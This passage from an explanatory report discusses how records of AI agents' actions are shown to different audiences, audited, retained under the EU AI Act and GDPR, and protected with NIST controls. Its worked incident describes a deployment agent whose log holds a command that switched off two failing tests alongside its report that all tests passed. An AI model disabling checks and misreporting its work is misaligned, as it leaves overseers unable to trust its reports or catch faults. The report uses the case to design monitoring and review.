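| Operator watching the agents | Current warnings, and whether anyone is handling them | A warning about the number of tests, which nobody has taken up |
| Auditor | Versions of the policy and the model, the reach of the agent's credentials, approvals and overrides | The release rule in force that day, and the name of the person who approved the database change |
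| Affected person | The one action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, who is responsible, and how to get it corrected | Their booking moved from 3 May to 4 May, and whom to contact |

Every view shows the same identifier for the action. A customer can quote it in a complaint, and an auditor can use it to find the original entry and check that the company's explanation matches it.

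In the exposure model, each view has its own F₀. Someone who breaks into a customer's account learns about one booking, and someone who steals the operator's session sees a warning but not the commands behind it. The developer's view remains almost as valuable to a thief as the full log. OpenClaw's scopes instead give everyone who is allowed to read a session the same conversation.

The view for affected people is the hardest to build. A single database command can change 400 bookings, and the agent's log may contain only that command. To tell each customer what happened, the company also has to record which rows changed and which customer each row belongs to. Giving one group a narrower view can therefore require the company to keep more detailed records.

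### The audit of 63 documents

The case for separate views rests partly on an audit of what public documents reveal about how agents are controlled. The researchers examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They coded whether each one let a reader clearly see particular functions. A code of "partial" meant that the document mentioned a mechanism but gave too little detail to show how it worked as a control.

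| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery, such as undoing the action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

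Rows that add up to 62 leave out one document because the function did not apply to it. Only one document clearly described a way to contest an action. It was not a research paper, and it covered AI systems in general rather than agents specifically.

Part of the gap comes from the coding rules, which made some functions easier to establish than others. A document could count as showing traces if it described a history of events. To count as showing a checkpoint, it had to describe a pause before a consequential action, and a general promise of human review was coded only as "partial". If clear and partial cases count together, traces appear in 60 documents, independent validators and recovery in 40 each, and means of contesting in 29. The order stays the same, but the difference is much smaller than 37 against one.

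The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample does not represent the whole field. One person did most of the coding, and the paper reports no check by a second coder. A study of how agents use tools also has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* limits its claim to what the public can see, since companies may have controls that they do not publish. Within that limit, the audit supports the view that people who write about agents explain what agents do much more fully than how anyone can stop, check or reverse those actions.

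### When showing activity replaces accountability

The paper warns that a company can respond to doubts about its agents by showing more of their activity without giving anyone the power to stop an action or have it corrected. The user receives a complete history but has to find the mistake in it, often after the damage is done. The paper follows Bovens (2007), who defines someone as accountable only if others can question them, judge their answer and require a correction. A log can provide evidence for that process, but it doesn't give anyone the power to require a correction.

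Separate views solve part of this problem. Without a view of their own, the customer whose booking moved may not know that an agent was involved. The view for affected people identifies the action and the company responsible, so the customer can make a specific complaint without seeing anyone else's booking.

But the booking can be corrected only if the company has a backup of the old dates and gives someone the authority to restore them and a deadline for doing so. Otherwise, the customer gets only a clearer account of the harm. The customer also sees this view too late to prevent the harm. A better checkpoint would have shown the person approving the database change that two tests were missing.

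The company also decides what goes into each view, and it has a stake in the outcome of complaints. An auditor can compare the customer's view with the original entry, which is a good reason to keep the full record even though few people should read it. The warning applies less to a live screen with a working stop button, because the person watching can still change what happens.

### What the AI Act requires

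The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

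The agent that deploys the booking website would probably fall outside both groups, because releasing software for a booking service is not one of the listed uses. If the same company had an agent select job applicants, the rules would probably cover that agent.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that assess compliance. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The rules cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

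The amendment did not change the four articles on logs and oversight. They divide the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
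| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider track its performance after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

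For other systems, the contents of the logs depend on their purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A company could therefore log that an agent rejected an applicant, which rule it applied and who reviewed the decision, and might not need to store the applicant's whole CV in the same log.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, and decide to disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The Act qualifies all of this with "as appropriate and proportionate".

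A feed like the Agent Status Protocol would not meet these requirements by itself, because it has no stop command and gives an overseer no information for interpreting a rejected application. A company could use it as the first screen and add a stop button and a way to open the evidence for a particular decision, which Article 14 does not require to be displayed continuously.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer's overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. A view that shows a problem to someone who lacks the authority to act on it would therefore fall short. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers and providers must both keep logs, and the provider's duty is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. Other laws, particularly those on personal data,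 take precedence over both retention rules.

### What the GDPR limits

The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, already applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so the booking company must follow it as soon as a customer's name enters an agent's log. The University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* states that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and that an organisation may not keep the data longer than that purpose requires. The organisation must also protect the data against unauthorised use, accidental loss and damage.

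The GDPR defines processing to include both storing and consulting personal data, so data minimisation applies to what the screen shows as well as what the log keeps. A company may have a good reason to keep a customer's address for an investigation but no reason to show it to everyone who watches the agent.

Security can also conflict with minimisation. To detect misuse, a company needs to record who opened a log, but that record contains personal data about its own staff. *Data Protection Principles*, published by Malta's data protection authority (the IDPC), also includes a duty to demonstrate compliance. An organisation that deletes every trace of how it handled personal data would struggle to do that. A short access record with a deletion date meets these needs better than keeping everything or nothing.

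The six-month minimum in the AI Act and the GDPR's limit on storage can also be in tension. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and makes the final decision. Bias in such an agent may become visible only across many decisions, long after the first applicants were rejected. Six months of detailed logs might not be enough to find the pattern, but keeping every CV for years would be hard to justify. A company could delete the CVs and keep the decisions with a few coded characteristics, if it had a lawful basis for keeping those too.

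A six-month minimum does not by itself justify keeping logs for much longer, as with the six-year default for Claude Code's transcripts.

A deletion schedule also needs a way to pause. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents needed to check compliance. The company would then have to stop automatically deleting those records while continuing to delete others on schedule.

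### Why keeping a log does not mean displaying it

The AI Act sets separate duties for recording, oversight and disclosure, and none of the four articles requires a company to put the log on a dashboard.

Regulators get access to the log through a different procedure. Under Article 21, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must give a competent authority access to the automatically generated logs when the authority explains in a request why it needs them. A log in a locked archive satisfies this duty as long as the provider can find and produce the right entries.

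According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people affected by decisions have the right to complain to a market surveillance authority and to obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. For a rejected job applicant, an explanation tied to the right log entry would be more useful than a record of thousands of tool calls, and it would avoid disclosing information about the other applicants.

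Full logs are still necessary because nobody knows beforehand which detail an investigation will need. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision by a trading agent from the records alone. The records would have to include the agent's inputs, the information it retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything required.

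Their fictional example shows why a summary is not enough. An altered headline reports an upgrade of the chip company NVIDIA, and a trading agent stores the belief that the outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. When a loss prompts a review, the agent's records show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The reviewer needs the original headline to explain the purchases and the broker's statement to discover the missing 200 shares.

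Ren and colleagues rank evidence partly by who can change it. An agent's explanation ranks lowest, its internal logs rank higher, and records from an exchange or broker rank highest. They recommend against approving any stage of the investment process on the agent's explanation alone. For the booking website, the equivalent of a broker's records would be a test report that the testing service stores where the deployment agent can't edit it.

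Financial supervisors have not yet settled how to apply this to agents. Ren and colleagues report that US guidance on managing model risk, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. OpenTelemetry provides fields for agents and tools, but none for details such as the reason for a trading order. Each firm therefore has to choose its own record format, and an auditor reviewing several firms may have to interpret several formats.

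### Full logs with few readers

Security engineers already have controls for records that must be complete but that few people should read. NIST collects many of them in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems, which other organisations also use. Its fifth revision, from 2020, predates today's AI agents, but its rules for audit records apply well to them.

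| Control | NIST's version | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A separate store | Keep audit records on a physically different system from the one they describe (AU-9(2)) | An attacker who breaks into the store gets everything in it |
| Few readers | Give people only the access their tasks require (AC-6), and give a chosen group read-only access to audit records (AU-9(6)) | Someone can steal a session from a member of that group |
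| Limited time | Automatically disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set period (AC-2(2)) | A thief can copy records before the period ends |
| Tamper evidence | Use cryptography to protect the integrity of audit records (AU-9(3)) | A false entry stays false if the agent wrote it that way |
| Separate duties | Divide sensitive duties among different people (AC-5), and let only a few privileged users manage logging (AU-9(4)) | Two people can collude |

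Separation of duties matters most when the people who run the agents caused the problem. If an engineer told the deployment agent to ignore failed tests, that engineer should not be able to edit the instruction out of the log. The agent should not be allowed to change old entries either, although it or its surrounding software must be able to add new ones. NIST also offers a stronger control, AU-9(5), which requires two people to approve deleting or moving audit records.

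*When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for limiting access by purpose as well as by role. With role limits alone, an investigator could browse old logs out of curiosity. If each request has to name an alert, a complaint or an audit, software can check that the named case exists and open only the records that belong to it.

The log store should record who looked at what, when and why. AU-9 includes an alert to chosen staff when the system detects unauthorised access to audit records. The alert cannot undo the disclosure, but the company can use it to identify which credentials to replace. The access record should be protected from the people it describes, and it should refer to log entries rather than copy their text, so that it doesn't become a second log containing secrets.

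These controls work best if the log contains less to begin with. Another NIST control, AU-3(3), limits personal information in audit records to elements identified in a privacy risk assessment. The booking agent's log could use a customer number instead of a name, and the table linking the two could stay in another system.

### One alert, one task, one hour

Suppose the booking company applies these controls. Its supervisors see only a status feed with a pause button, and a separate store holds 90 days of logs from the 12 agents. One afternoon, the deployment agent has updated two servers and is about to start on the third.

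1. At 14:02, a checking program finds 212 test results where it expected 214. It sends the code "test-count-mismatch", and a warning appears beside the deployment task.
2. The supervisor pauses the agent. This takes one click and doesn't require access to the log.
3. At 14:05, an investigator asks to read the log for that task and gives the warning as the reason. The access software confirms that the warning exists and that the investigator is on duty.
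4. At 14:07, the software opens the log for one hour. The investigator can read 60 commands and their output, with known credentials masked, but can't change anything or send the agent an instruction.
5. The investigator finds the two failed tests, the command that switched them off, and the agent's report that all the tests had passed. The company keeps the third server on the old version and restores the first two.
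6. At 15:07, access ends. The next day, a colleague who doesn't run the agents checks which entries the investigator opened against the reason for the request.

At the earlier rate of one live credential per 1,000 commands, 60 commands have about a 6 per cent chance of exposing at least one if the masking fails completely. The full 90-day history of 216,000 commands would almost certainly expose some. A thief who steals the investigator's session during the hour can read only the 60 commands, and none at all on an ordinary day when there is no warning to investigate.

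An attacker who has stolen an investigator's login and also controls an agent could make the agent trigger a warning, creating a reason to open its log. Access would still be limited to one task, and the supervisor would see the warning. Requiring a second person's approval would offer more protection, particularly for logs from the finance agent.

An investigation may also need logs from more than one task. In Ren and colleagues' example, the bad headline entered the trading agent's memory four days before the second purchase, so the log of that purchase alone might show the agent's belief but not its source. The company can link related records in advance so that an investigator can trace the belief to the earlier entry and request that entry without opening everything in between.

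Even with good links, the cause can be hard to find. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2 per cent. An investigator may have to make several requests, and each adds a delay that a supervisor with unrestricted access would avoid.

### When there is no time to ask

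That delay is the main objection to restricting logs. If an agent starts deleting bookings at two in the morning while the person who approves access is asleep, twenty minutes of paperwork could do the company far more harm than letting an investigator see a few unnecessary records. Staff who expect such delays may also keep private copies of logs, which would defeat the controls.

The most urgent response should not depend on reading the log. The supervisor can stop the agent from the status screen, and another engineer can revoke its database key. These actions limit the damage while the investigator works out what happened. The company should not make access to the log a condition for using the stop button.

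The investigator may still need the log at once, for example to learn which bookings to restore or whether another agent has the same instruction. The company can let the investigator open it immediately by declaring an emergency, often called "breaking the glass". NIST control AC-3(10) covers an audited override of access controls, under conditions and by roles that the organisation chooses in advance. The override should notify another person as soon as someone uses it, close after a fixed time, and require a review the next working day.

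European law allows a similar order of events for biometric searches. Under Article 26, police who use AI to search recorded images for a suspect may, in certain cases, request authorisation up to 48 hours later. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it. The rule doesn't cover logs, but it shows that people can act before getting approval and still be subject to review.

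Reviewing access afterwards protects logs less well than requiring approval beforehand. If a thief uses break-glass access, the immediate notice may cut the session short, but the thief keeps any data already returned. An emergency grant should therefore open only the affected agent's recent log and should never include the right to alter records. The investigator can widen the grant if the problem turns out to involve other agents, with a new notice each time.

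Frequent use of emergency access would also weaken the review. If engineers use it ten times a week because ordinary requests take half a day, the reviewer will soon approve all ten uses without checking them. The company should then make ordinary access faster, perhaps by granting it automatically when a request matches an open warning, as in the afternoon case.

A company with three engineers may have nobody independent to do the review, since all of them run the agents. It could send the notices to an outside security firm. The firm would need to know who opened which task, when and why, but would not need to read the log. It could ask the owner about anything odd.
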